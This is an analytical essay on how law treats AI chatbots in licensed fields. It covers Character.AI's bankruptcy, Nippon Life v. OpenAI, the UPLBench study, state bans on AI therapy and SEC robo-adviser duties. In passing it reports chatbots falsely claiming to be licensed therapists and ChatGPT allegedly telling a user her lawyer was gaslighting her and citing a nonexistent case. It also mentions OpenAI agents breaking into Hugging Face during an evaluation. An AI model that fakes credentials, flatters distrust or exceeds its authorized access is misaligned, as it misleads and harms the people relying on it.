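Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). In December it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition to buy the app, for a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

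Bankruptcy does not generally stop a state from enforcing its licensing laws, so the board's suit could continue. But an order against Character Technologies would achieve little once another company bought the app, unless the order also bound the buyer. The board could sue the buyer if its characters also claimed licenses, but it would probably need a new investigation, whereas a doctor's disciplinary record is harder to leave behind by moving to a new practice.

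The sale also exposes a gap in confidentiality. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that users discussed their mental health with characters, some of which presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. Forty attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, asked for protections in any sale. Forty-two later objected to the terms for transferring the chat histories, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

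The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18, and that other users' information will move with the app so they can keep their chats. A psychiatrist who sells a practice also passes on the patients' records, but medical privacy law requires the buyer to protect them. Emilie's users must rely mainly on general privacy law and the company's privacy promises, which the attorneys general want the court to hold the buyer to.

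## Nippon Life v. OpenAI: whether software can practice law

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI, accusing it of practicing law in Illinois because ChatGPT advised a woman on her lawsuit and drafted her court papers. The insurer doesn't allege that ChatGPT ever claimed to be a lawyer, whereas Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI rests mainly on a chatbot's false claim to hold a license.

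### A settled claim and nearly 90 filings

Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, whose staff had disability insurance from Nippon Life. Some news reports, including RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, mistakenly call her a former employee of the insurer.

According to Nippon Life's complaint (2026), the insurer approved Dela Torre's claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019 and stopped paying in November 2021, after deciding that she was no longer disabled. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. She received a payment, gave up all claims connected with the policy and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice," meaning she could not bring the same case again.

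A year later she told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case. He replied on January 7, 2025, that she had signed a release and that the case was permanently closed. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case.

Dela Torre's lawyer was right about the likely result, but she could still ask the court to reopen the case. A federal rule gives a party one year to do so on the grounds of fraud or newly discovered evidence, and she began representing herself two days before that year ran out. Her motion accused her former lawyers of pressuring her to sign a blank signature page. The judge denied it in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit." She then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit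 she had brought against two other companies.

By the insurer's count, Dela Torre filed 30 more documents in the first case and 58 in the second, though its lists include one document twice. She has described ChatGPT as a tool for people like her who have no lawyer, so she evidently used it. The evidence that ChatGPT helped with every filing is weaker. The insurer points to similar phrasing, matching scales-of-justice icons, and a citation to a nonexistent South Carolina federal decision, *Carr v. Gateway*. ChatGPT produced the same citation when asked about the case. A real 2011 Illinois Supreme Court decision has that name and also concerns arbitration, so the model may have garbled it.

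### What the insurer has to prove

The insurer wants $300,000 for its costs, or roughly $3,400 per filing, and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop helping Dela Torre and stop practicing law in Illinois. The order against practicing law would affect far more people than the damages, since OpenAI might have to stop ChatGPT from giving legal advice to anyone in the state.

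| Claim | What the insurer must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it | She told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case before she asked ChatGPT |
| Abuse of process | Dela Torre misused the courts for an improper purpose, and OpenAI knowingly helped | The complaint names no OpenAI employee who knew about her filings |
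| Unlicensed practice of law | OpenAI practiced law in Illinois without a license | The insurer was her opponent, and the statute treats a violation as contempt of court |

Whether the insurer recovers any money therefore probably depends on the first two claims, which both require some kind of knowledge or intent. The unlicensed-practice claim requires neither, so it is harder for OpenAI to defeat by arguing that software has no knowledge.

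### A tool, or the company that runs it

An OpenAI spokesperson said the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever," according to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. In May 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that ChatGPT has no legal knowledge or skill to apply because it is software and not a person, RTÉ reported. OpenAI also said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do it, and that the judge in her case could decide whether her arguments were proper. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarizes the motion as blaming faulty filings on users who misuse the product.

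The insurer replied that it had sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tools. The insurer also argued that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*).

The first part of this reply is convincing, because if a company sold legal advice through a recorded phone line, nobody would ask whether the recording was a person. The argument about monitoring is much weaker, because software that scans millions of chats for abuse doesn't give anyone at OpenAI knowledge of one woman's settlement. The insurer later cited OpenAI's report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" on a goal. But those agents were working on a cybersecurity evaluation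 in 2026, so their behavior is weak evidence of what ChatGPT did in January 2025.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of arguing both that ChatGPT does useful legal work and that it merely predicts words. Those positions are compatible, since a calculator is useful without understanding arithmetic. But they don't help OpenAI much against a function-based rule, which depends on what service someone received.

OpenAI's usage policy is more awkward for the company. The ABA Journal reports that it forbids using ChatGPT for legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved, and people who represent themselves usually don't have one. The insurer dates this policy to October 29, 2025, months after Dela Torre began asking for help. Eran Kahana, a lawyer writing in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, dates it to October 2024, which would be before her first chat. He also thinks product liability,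 the route Megan Garcia took against Character.AI, would fit the facts better than unlicensed practice.

The motion to dismiss was still pending in October 2026.

### The statute the insurer left out

The insurer relied on Illinois's Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s and provides that "no person" may practice law without a license. OpenAI relies on that wording when it argues that ChatGPT is not a person. Kalish points out that a second Illinois statute fits the defendant better: the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, passed in 1917, which bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. The act is law's version of the corporate practice ban, and it followed decades in which companies had begun to compete with lawyers for work outside the courtroom.

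Under the 1917 act, the insurer could have avoided the argument over personhood, because OpenAI's operating company is plainly a corporation. The parties would instead dispute whether ChatGPT's answers are legal services and whether OpenAI provides them or only supplies software that the user operates.

Nippon Life's claim may survive even though it leaves out the 1917 act. The law often counts corporations as persons, and Illinois courts have punished them for practicing law. The insurer takes its definition of legal practice from a 1933 case about a corporation, a taxpayers' association that hired lawyers to challenge its members' property taxes. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the association was practicing law. But a judge who wanted a narrow ruling could decide that the Attorney Act covers only individuals. OpenAI would then win without a decision on whether its product gives legal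 advice, and a later plaintiff could sue under the 1917 act.

The insurer has a good case on the conduct itself. The 1933 definition covers preparing court papers and "all advice to clients" on legal matters. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) concludes that a human who did what ChatGPT did would probably have practiced law without a license. It relies on *Togstad*, a 1980 Minnesota case in which the court held that a lawyer takes on a client by giving advice a reasonable person would rely on.

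*Togstad* was a malpractice suit by a client, but the plaintiff here is the insurer, Dela Torre's opponent. A lawyer's duty of care would have protected Dela Torre. A competent lawyer would have told her that the motion was likely to fail and checked that *Carr v. Gateway* existed. Lawyers generally owe no such duty to the other side, so even if the insurer won on every claim, it would remain unclear whether a user can sue OpenAI for bad legal advice.

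### What Texas did about Quicken Family Lawyer

In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that a piece of software, Quicken Family Lawyer, was practicing law without a license, as Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) recount in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*. The program asked users questions and produced documents such as wills from their answers.

The Texas legislature overrode the decision within months by amending the state's definition of legal practice to exclude software that states "clearly and conspicuously" that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. An appeals court then threw out the order against the program's publisher.

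The amendment made the program legal if it carried a notice, although its questions and the wills it produced stayed the same. That was reasonable for software whose forms lawyers could inspect before anyone bought it. ChatGPT writes new documents for each user, so nobody can check them all in advance. OpenAI could still argue that the Texas exemption covers ChatGPT, but it might have to show that its warning is conspicuous and not just a sentence in the terms of use.

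### Testing 23 models against 65 court cases

Escher and colleagues built UPLBench, a test named for the unauthorized practice of law, to measure how often chatbots do work that courts reserve for lawyers. They collected 65 cases about people who had sought legal help from someone without a license. The cases came from 33 state and federal forums and concerned immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law.

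The researchers turned each case into a conversation with three requests. In one, based on an Ohio case, a couple behind on their mortgage ask which documents to file in court, then ask for help writing them, and finally ask for other authorities to cite. Under the scoring rules, a chatbot may explain how foreclosure works and list the usual options. A response counts as unlicensed practice if it tells the couple which document to file, supplies a template or cites a specific case for their claim.

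The team put these conversations to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. They ran each conversation three times with the user's state included and three times without it, which produced 26,910 responses. Another AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, labeled the responses. On a sample of 102, its agreement with each of two researchers was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers' agreement with each other was 0.78. The labels are good enough to compare models, but the exact percentages could easily be off by a few points.

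| Finding | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Legal advice, all models | 58.4% |
| Legal advice, lowest model (Llama 3.3 70B) | 20.3% |
| Legal advice, highest model (DeepSeek R1) | 88.5% |
| Legal advice, average of three OpenAI models | 76.1% |
| Referral to a lawyer or other outside help, all models | 81.0% |
| Referral, lowest model (OpenAI's chat-latest) | 38.8% |

The researchers tested three OpenAI models, two of which were released after the date the insurer gives for the ban on tailored legal advice. The ban restricts what users may do with ChatGPT, but it evidently didn't stop the underlying models from answering. The researchers used OpenAI's interface for developers, so the ChatGPT app may behave somewhat differently.

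Newer models gave legal advice more often, and the trend was unlikely to be due to chance. But part of it may reflect which models the researchers could test. All the models from before October 2025 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and some were very small. The six proprietary models came later. Escher and colleagues also report that newer models refer users to lawyers less often, but that decline was not statistically significant.

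In January 2026 Anthropic dropped an instruction telling its models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice. Researchers found that Claude Fable 5, released that June, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. The policy change probably contributed, but the gap may also reflect a difference in capability, since Haiku was Anthropic's default free model and Fable its top paid one.

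### Four lawyers read the transcripts

A chatbot can break the licensing rule and still give excellent advice. To judge quality, the researchers asked four lawyers to review ten conversations each. They found problems in every field:

- **Personal injury:** Some chatbots didn't ask people hurt in car accidents about neurological symptoms, which clients often fail to mention. One suggested threatening to report an insurer to the state, which the reviewing lawyer said might count as extortion.
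- **Foreclosure:** Asked how to stop a sale of the home, chatbots suggested bankruptcy without finding out whether the owners could afford to keep it.
- **Immigration:** One chatbot asked about overstayed visas and past arrests, although the answers would not have a lawyer's confidentiality.

The lack of privilege is hard to fix by improving the model. Stanford Law School describes two federal rulings from February 10, 2026. A New York judge held that privilege did not protect a criminal defendant's work with Claude, because privilege requires a relationship with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client. A Michigan judge protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself, treating the chatbot as a tool rather than a person to whom she had disclosed it. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a tool can therefore help some users keep their legal strategy private.

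The lawyers' comments identify ways chatbots fail, but they can't establish how often they fail. Four people read 40 conversations, some of them with models from 2023, and had no advice from human lawyers for comparison. They also praised some responses, such as those that listed places to get help.

### Where the benchmark stops

Escher and colleagues conclude that chatbots "routinely violate existing legal doctrines." That goes further than their evidence, as they partly concede in their list of limitations. The old rulings concern human advisers and the organizations they worked for. A court might treat software differently, and in Texas a clear enough warning might make the same answer lawful.

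The scoring is also strict. In the Ohio example, any template counts as unlicensed practice, though bookshops have long sold legal forms. The researchers wrote requests meant to draw out forbidden advice, so the 58.4 percent figure does not describe ordinary use. The benchmark also cannot show whether a user who followed the advice would end up better off than one with no help.

### Who benefits from enforcement

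Many people go to court without a lawyer because they can't afford one. Pierga reports that people representing themselves brought half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025. Without ChatGPT, they may have only a form book or no help at all, so banning chatbots from giving legal advice could harm them.

The licensing rule also protects lawyers from competition. Escher and colleagues cite research showing that lawyers file more complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious consumer injuries in a year. The suit against OpenAI fits this pattern, since the plaintiff is an insurance company that wants to stop paying for litigation. Kahana finds it ironic that an insurer with its own lawyers is suing over the only legal help an unrepresented person could get.

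That description suits other people better than Dela Torre. She had a lawyer, who answered her within four days and gave her sound advice. ChatGPT allegedly persuaded her to distrust him. Better access to legal help is valuable only if the help is at least roughly right, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Escher and colleagues cite a study in which people who drafted court papers with AI had worse outcomes, although they may have had weaker cases.

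Courts hold people who represent themselves responsible for errors in the legal help they get from AI. A Missouri appeals court penalized a man without a lawyer $10,000 for a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases, and a Michigan litigant had to pay $2,900. In January 2026 a federal appeals court declined to punish another self-represented litigant, but warned that such litigants must still "shoulder responsibility" for accuracy. A lawyer who filed invented citations would personally face sanctions and might owe the client compensation, but OpenAI would face neither under its theory of the case.

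A statewide ban would be a poor remedy for this, because it would take away good answers along with bad ones. States could instead let chatbots give legal advice if the company checks every case citation in a court paper and compensates users for sanctions over invented ones. These conditions wouldn't catch a hopeless motion like Dela Torre's, but they would deal with invented citations, which most users can't easily check for without software.

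### Law firms with a technology company attached

A company can also bring AI into legal practice by working with a lawyer-owned firm. Almost every state bars lawyers from sharing legal fees with nonlawyers or practicing in a firm that nonlawyers partly own. Arizona dropped its ban in 2021, and England's regulator has approved an AI-based law firm, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). Elsewhere, investors can use the same structure as in medicine, a management services organization (MSO) that supplies the software, staff and marketing while lawyers own the practice.

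Atrium, founded in San Francisco in 2017, paired a technology company that raised about $75 million with a separate law firm, and closed in 2020. In 2025, Norm Ai launched an affiliated law firm, Norm Law LLP, and announced a $50 million investment from Blackstone. The same year, the Texas bar's ethics committee accepted law firms' use of management services organizations (MSOs), as long as the lawyers keep their independent judgment and don't split legal fees. The fee rule makes it risky for an MSO to charge a law firm a percentage of its revenue, though some states allow such fees in medicine.

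Clients of such a firm have protections that ChatGPT's users lack. The firm owes them a lawyer's duty of care, and legal ethics rules generally forbid it to limit its malpractice liability in advance unless the client has independent legal advice. A lawyer who files a motion must sign it and can be sanctioned if it is frivolous, which is a good reason to refuse one like Dela Torre's. As at Lotus, the protection weakens if each lawyer has to approve too many drafts a day. People who can't afford a lawyer are likely to keep using ChatGPT.

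## Illinois and the states that reserve therapy for licensed people

Nippon Life has to persuade a judge that a software company can be a "person" under an Illinois law from the mid-1800s. Illinois settled that question for therapy with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. The act applies to any "individual, corporation, or entity" and mentions AI by name. Ruder counts six other states that had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026: Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, though the Colorado and Tennessee laws restrict only what a company claims about its chatbot.

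### What the Illinois act reserves

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer these services to the public in Illinois, with or without AI, unless a licensed individual conducts them.

On its own, the word "improve" would cover a breathing exercise, but the act exempts religious counseling, peer support from people who have had similar problems, and public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy."

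Licensed therapists may still use AI, within limits.

| AI may | AI may not |
|---|---|
| Schedule, bill and draft messages about logistics | Make therapeutic decisions independently |
| Keep records and therapy notes | Communicate with clients therapeutically, which includes offering empathy to someone in distress |
| Draft treatment plans that the therapist reviews and approves | Detect emotions or mental states |

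The therapist keeps full responsibility for what the AI produces. Before AI helps with a recorded or transcribed session, the client must consent in writing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count.

The ban on detecting emotions is too broad. National Law Review's *Illinois Becomes the First State to Regulate the Use of AI* (2025) warns that the act creates problems for software that recognizes a user's distress and acts on it. Even a therapist who uses AI only to flag worrying messages, and personally reads each one, may be breaking the law.

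After a hearing, the state's professional regulator can fine a company or person up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation. A company that gave AI therapy to 500 people in Illinois could owe up to $5 million if each user counts as a separate violation, but no more than $10,000 if the whole service counts as one.

Injured users get none of this money, and the act gives them no right to sue. But Illinois courts generally accept the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence, so the act could still help someone who brings an ordinary injury suit.

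### Why a second company doesn't help

Suppose a company tries the telehealth structure. Its management services organization (MSO) owns a therapy chatbot, and a psychologist owns the professional corporation (PC) that treats the clients. The chatbot talks with 5,000 people, and the psychologist approves the transcripts the next morning.

Both companies would have a problem. The psychologist may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients at all, so approving the transcripts afterward wouldn't help. The MSO would be offering therapy that no licensed person conducts. The MSO could replace the psychologist with another owner, but the same rule would apply.

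A company might instead use a professional corporation owned by a psychiatrist, because the act leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional. Read literally, that omission would hurt the company, because the act would bar even psychiatrists from providing therapy. A court would surely avoid that result. But if it did so by holding that the act doesn't cover physicians at all, the psychiatrist's corporation could offer the chatbot under medical licensing law alone.

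The act also does not address some older problems. An MSO can still use its contracts to control human therapists, as California alleged Carbon Health did with doctors. Because AI is allowed to draft treatment plans, one therapist could approve 200 a day, much as a doctor at Lotus might.

### How the other six laws differ

Only three of the six laws follow Illinois in forbidding companies to provide the service itself.

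| State | In force | What a company may not do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | Provide, advertise or offer therapy that no licensed person conducts | Fine of up to $10,000 per violation |
| Maine | July 2026 | Much the same | Possible violation of the unfair trade practices law |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Much the same | State investigation, but no set fine for offering AI therapy |
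| Vermont | June 2026 | Provide, advertise or offer mental health services that no professional provides | Suits by the attorney general or private parties |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Program AI specifically to do a therapist's work, or claim that it can | Penalty of up to $15,000 per violation |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Claim or imply that AI provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed therapist | Consumer protection law |
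| Tennessee | July 2026 | Advertise or represent AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation, and private suits |

Maine's governor signed the state's law in April 2026, according to the Maine Legislature's record of *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Orrick, a law firm that tracks AI laws, says the law exempts both approved research and AI that federal health agencies have authorized.

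Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey by the maker of a mental health app, reports that Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois act almost word for word. However, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) lets AI communicate with a client who already has a treatment relationship with a therapist. The therapist must supervise but is not responsible for "vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs." If the AI gives the client dangerous advice, the therapist can therefore blame the vendor, and the act sets no fine for the vendor. The client would have to rely on product liability or ordinary negligence.

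As introduced, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) barred services that represented AI as providing therapy. The final version bars companies from providing the services, whatever they claim. However, it defines mental health services as involving both therapeutic communication and therapeutic decisions, and it defines a decision as a final clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment. A company could therefore argue that its chatbot only communicates and makes no such determinations. Vermont also accepts some unlicensed psychotherapists as professionals, so its law reserves therapy for people more than for license holders.

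The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) regulates both claims about AI and its design. It bars companies from offering AI that is "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Nevada is stricter than Illinois with therapists, allowing them to use AI only for administrative work.

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* is weaker than its supporters suggest. One sponsor, Gretchen Rydin, said in Digital Health Insights that it requires "all clinical treatment and psychotherapy" to come from a licensed human. The law strictly limits therapists, who may let AI communicate with a client therapeutically only while they take part in real time. But for a company with no therapists, it limits only the claims made in advertising, in the interface and in the AI's output. The output rule would apply to a character like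 Emilie. Otherwise, a software company can offer, under a different name, the same chatbot that a licensed therapist risks discipline for using carelessly. Colorado's older licensing law may still apply to that company, but the new law doesn't settle whether it does.

Tennessee's rule is only one sentence long, but LexBlog (2026) considers it potentially significant because private parties can sue under it.

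California considered a similar approach in SB 903, which would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set some*). Moen says the state vetoed its AI therapy bill, but California still has AB 489, which bans AI that implies it holds a health care license.

### One conversation under three labels

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has barely slept since losing his job and believes he will never work again. The chatbot asks him to write down that belief, list the evidence against it and plan one useful thing to do tomorrow. These are standard techniques of cognitive behavioral therapy, which tries to change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

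Three companies offer this exact conversation. The first sells an "AI therapist for depression." The second sells a "resilience coach" with a clear notice that it does not replace clinical care. The third runs a general chatbot that also writes emails and code.

| State | AI therapist | Resilience coach | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Forbidden | Disputed | Probably allowed |
| Nevada | Forbidden | Disputed | Allowed unless the company has it claim to provide care |
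| Colorado | Forbidden | Allowed if it doesn't diagnose or treat disorders | Allowed unless it claims to provide therapy |
| Tennessee | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed unless the company presents it as a professional |

The Illinois regulator could argue that the coach is meant to improve the man's mental health and therefore provides therapy. The company would claim the exemption for self-help material that doesn't purport to offer therapy. A program that questions a man about his beliefs and responds to his answers is not much like a self-help book, so the regulator has a reasonable case. But the exemption depends on what the product purports to be, so the label matters even under a rule based on what the product does.

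Nevada's self-help exemption is narrower because it protects advertisements and statements about self-help products but doesn't clearly protect a system programmed to do a therapist's work. So Nevada could have the best chance of stopping the coach, though it would have to show that the same exercise would be professional care if a human coach led it. Colorado explicitly exempts coaching, journaling, mood monitoring and similar tools that carry a notice and don't diagnose or treat mental disorders.

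The law is hardest to apply to the general chatbot, because nobody programmed it specifically for therapy and its owner can say that the user chose the subject. So the product with the least clinical design carries the least legal risk, although the man receives the same help from all three.

### Blocked apps, new labels and no known fines

Some companies changed their products soon after the Illinois act took effect. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the therapy app Ash had blocked users in Illinois. People who downloaded it there saw a message asking them to complain to their legislators that the law had banned Ash but not general chatbots. Another app, Earkick, stopped describing its chatbot as an AI counselor and began calling it a chatbot for self-care.

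Ash's complaint was self-interested but largely correct. Earkick's change shows how easy the alternative can be, since a company can reword its website without changing any conversation. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, closed its app in June 2025, before the Illinois act. Its founder mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the closure is poor evidence of the effects of state bans.

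Illinois does not appear to have fined anyone under the act. The prospect of a fine evidently led Ash to stop offering its service there, but no one has tested the harder case of a company that keeps its service and stops calling it "therapy."

### New York's alternative: letting users sue

New York bill S7263 would rely on users to enforce the rules. Its sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, presents it as a response to chatbots falsely presented as licensed. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) argues that someone harmed by such a chatbot's advice should be able to seek damages.

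The wording covers much more than impersonation. A company could not permit its chatbot to give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The rule depends on what the chatbot does, and it would apply to several professions, including law and medicine.

Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that users could sue for actual damages, and that a company could not avoid liability by disclosing that its chatbot isn't human. Users could also recover attorneys' fees for willful violations, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The bill makes the deployer liable and excludes a developer that only licenses its technology. If a clinic built a chatbot on OpenAI's model, the patient would sue the clinic, while a ChatGPT user would sue OpenAI, which runs that service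 itself.

Suppose a woman stops taking an antidepressant on a chatbot's advice and ends up with $40,000 in hospital bills. If she proved her case under the New York bill, the deployer would owe her the $40,000. In Illinois, the state could fine the company, but she would need another legal claim to recover anything.

Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* objects that the bill leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. This is a serious problem because "substantive" information includes most of what makes a chatbot useful. The bill could also be harsher on chatbots than malpractice law is on therapists, who are liable only for care below the professional standard. The quoted wording contains no such test, so a company could owe damages for advice that a competent therapist might also have given. The company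 might respond by preventing its chatbot from discussing depression at all. Legislators could fix this by making the company liable only when its chatbot's advice falls below the standard for a licensed professional.

The bill cleared a Senate committee 6 to 0, according to StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots from giving legal, medical*. It had not become law by early July 2026, when the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) page listed it in the Senate Rules Committee.

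### Who loses access under a ban

Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada may be prematurely denying people a safe and effective treatment. Many of those people have few alternatives. In 2024 the federal Health Resources and Services Administration counted about 122 million Americans living in areas with too few mental health professionals.

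Trials also suggest that a carefully designed chatbot can help. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to either a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, participants with depression who used Therabot improved by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale, compared with 2.6 points for those on the waiting list. In an older two-week trial of 70 students, Woebot reduced depression symptoms more than a self-help e-book did.

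A waiting list is a fair comparison for somebody who can't find a therapist, but a weak one if a therapist is available. The larger limitation is that the Dartmouth researchers monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be in danger or the chatbot answered badly. The result therefore supports a supervised chatbot more than an unsupervised one. It also provides little evidence about ChatGPT, which the researchers did not test.

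Supporters of the bans worry most about crises. State Senator Judy Amabile, quoted by Colorado House Democrats, pointed to lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots and said that chatbots must not replace certified professionals. Trials as small as Therabot's can't rule out rare failures in a crisis. If a chatbot badly mishandled a crisis for one user in 1,000, there would be about a 90 percent chance that none of the 106 people assigned to Therabot would be affected, yet the same rate would mean about 1,000 failures among a million users.

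But some of the best-known lawsuits concern companion or general chatbots, which these laws mostly don't cover. Banning therapy apps could push people toward those chatbots, though nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

The supporters' argument about accountability is stronger. Illinois House Democrats' *Rep Barbara Hernandez backs AI healthcare reform bill* (2025) quotes Hernandez comparing AI therapy to having stomach pain diagnosed by someone who is only pretending to have medical training. Therabot's successful trial weakens the comparison, since a fake doctor has no such evidence. But the trial doesn't give users a therapist's confidentiality, a licensing board to complain to or an insurer to collect from.

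Illinois also makes it hard to gather better evidence. Its act has no exception for research, so a licensed psychologist there apparently can't run a trial like Dartmouth's. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont allow some research. Vermont also lets professionals prescribe or recommend an FDA-cleared digital treatment if they review and approve the care. This would take much less of a therapist's time than weekly sessions, and the patient would still have a professional who owes them a duty of care.

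## Investment advice software: a duty that follows the activity

Illinois reserves therapy for licensed people, so a software company can't offer it there even if it is willing to accept a therapist's duties. Under the *Investment Advisers Act of 1940*, by contrast, a company that gives investment advice for pay is itself the adviser. It owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must act with care and put their interests first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, applies this duty to companies whose advice comes from software.

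### Who counts as an investment adviser

The main part of the Act's definition has five elements, and an automated service can meet all of them.

| Element | How an automated service can meet it |
|---|---|
| A "person" | The Act counts a company as a person, and a company runs the software |
| Compensation | The client pays a fee, or the company profits from the client's account |
| Engages in the business | The company offers advice regularly |
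| Advises others | The software sends recommendations to clients |
| About securities | The recommendations concern stocks, bonds or funds |

The first element leaves no room for OpenAI's defense in the Nippon Life case that ChatGPT is not a person.

States still license the individuals who represent an advisory firm. Fox Business' *AI-powered investment platform becomes first non-human financial advisor regulated by SEC* describes how the company Global Predictions registered its service, PortfolioPilot. The headline is misleading, because the registered adviser was Global Predictions, not the AI. The company's chief executive, Alexander Harmsen, and its chief compliance officer had to pass the exam that human advisers take, but the company could hold the registration itself, without finding a licensed professional to own a separate firm.

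### Where the fiduciary duty comes from

The SEC enforces the duty mainly through the Act's ban on defrauding clients. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the defendant sold a stock newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960, it bought shares, recommended them to subscribers as long-term investments, and soon sold its own shares at a profit, without telling subscribers about the trades. The lower courts had required proof that the company intended to injure its clients or that they had lost money. The Supreme Court required neither, reasoning that Congress had recognized the adviser's fiduciary role and meant to expose such conflicts of interest.

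Interactive Brokers' *Spotlight Investment Advisers Act of 1940 Fiduciary Duty* explains that an adviser can violate the Act even if the client loses nothing. The SEC can therefore act earlier than a malpractice plaintiff, who has to prove an injury.

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides an adviser's duty into care and loyalty. Under the duty of care, the adviser must understand the client's goals well enough to give advice in the client's best interest. It must also seek good terms when it chooses who carries out the client's trades, and monitor the client's investments if the relationship is ongoing. Under the duty of loyalty, it must eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The SEC says the duty also covers advisers exempt from registration, so a company can't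 avoid it by failing to register.

### Applying the duty to a questionnaire

A robo-adviser is an online service that asks clients about their finances and uses software to choose and manage a portfolio. In 2017 the SEC's staff confirmed that registered robo-advisers owe the same fiduciary duty as other advisers, according to Willkie's *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers* (2017).

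The main difficulty is finding out enough about the client. Suppose a man plans to spend $80,000 on a house next year, and a robo-adviser puts the money in stocks because its questionnaire had no question about when he would need it. A human adviser would probably have asked. Financial Planning's *New SEC robo advisor guidance spotlights disclosure, client communication* quotes the SEC staff's view that an adviser must reasonably determine that its advice suits the client's "financial situation and investment objectives." So the company has to put the necessary questions into its software. The staff also suggested that the software flag contradictory answers and that companies test their algorithms.

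Although the duty itself is binding, the National Law Review cautions that the staff's disclosure recommendations lack the force of law and that a company does not automatically breach its duty by ignoring one.

### Schwab's free service and its hidden cost

The largest robo-adviser case concerned Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. Unlike most robo-advisers, Schwab charged no fee for advice, as Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (2022) explains. Instead, Schwab required clients to keep a preset share of their money in cash. From March 2015 through November 2018, that share ranged from 6 to 29.4 percent, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, which lent it at higher rates than it paid clients.

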